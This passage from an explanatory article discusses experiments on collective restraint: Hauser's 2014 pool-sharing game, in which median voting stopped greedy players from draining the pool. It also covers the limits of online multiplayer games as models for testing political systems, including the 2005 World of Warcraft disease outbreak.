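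In 2014 Oliver Hauser and colleagues tested a much simpler game, in which each member of a five-person group could take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. The pool refilled for the next group only if the group left at least half. When players chose individually, one greedy player could ruin the pool, and most pools soon ran out. When all players had to take the median of the amounts they voted for, the pools lasted. Voting restrained a selfish minority, but the players knew exactly how much they could safely take, unlike people facing a new technology.

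Online games with many players are the closest existing model for the playground, but Špecián acknowledges that their players don't represent the public and that the games leave little room for political innovation. Unlike people on Earth, players can also leave a failing group. However, a designer could stage hundreds of simulated disasters and compare how each system handled them.

Players might not behave as they would in real life. In 2005 a programming error in *World of Warcraft* let an infectious disease spread among players' characters. Some players tried to help, some fled and carried the disease to new cities, and others spread it deliberately. Epidemiologists found this interesting because people do some of these things in real epidemics. But characters who died could soon come back to life, so players had little reason to be careful.
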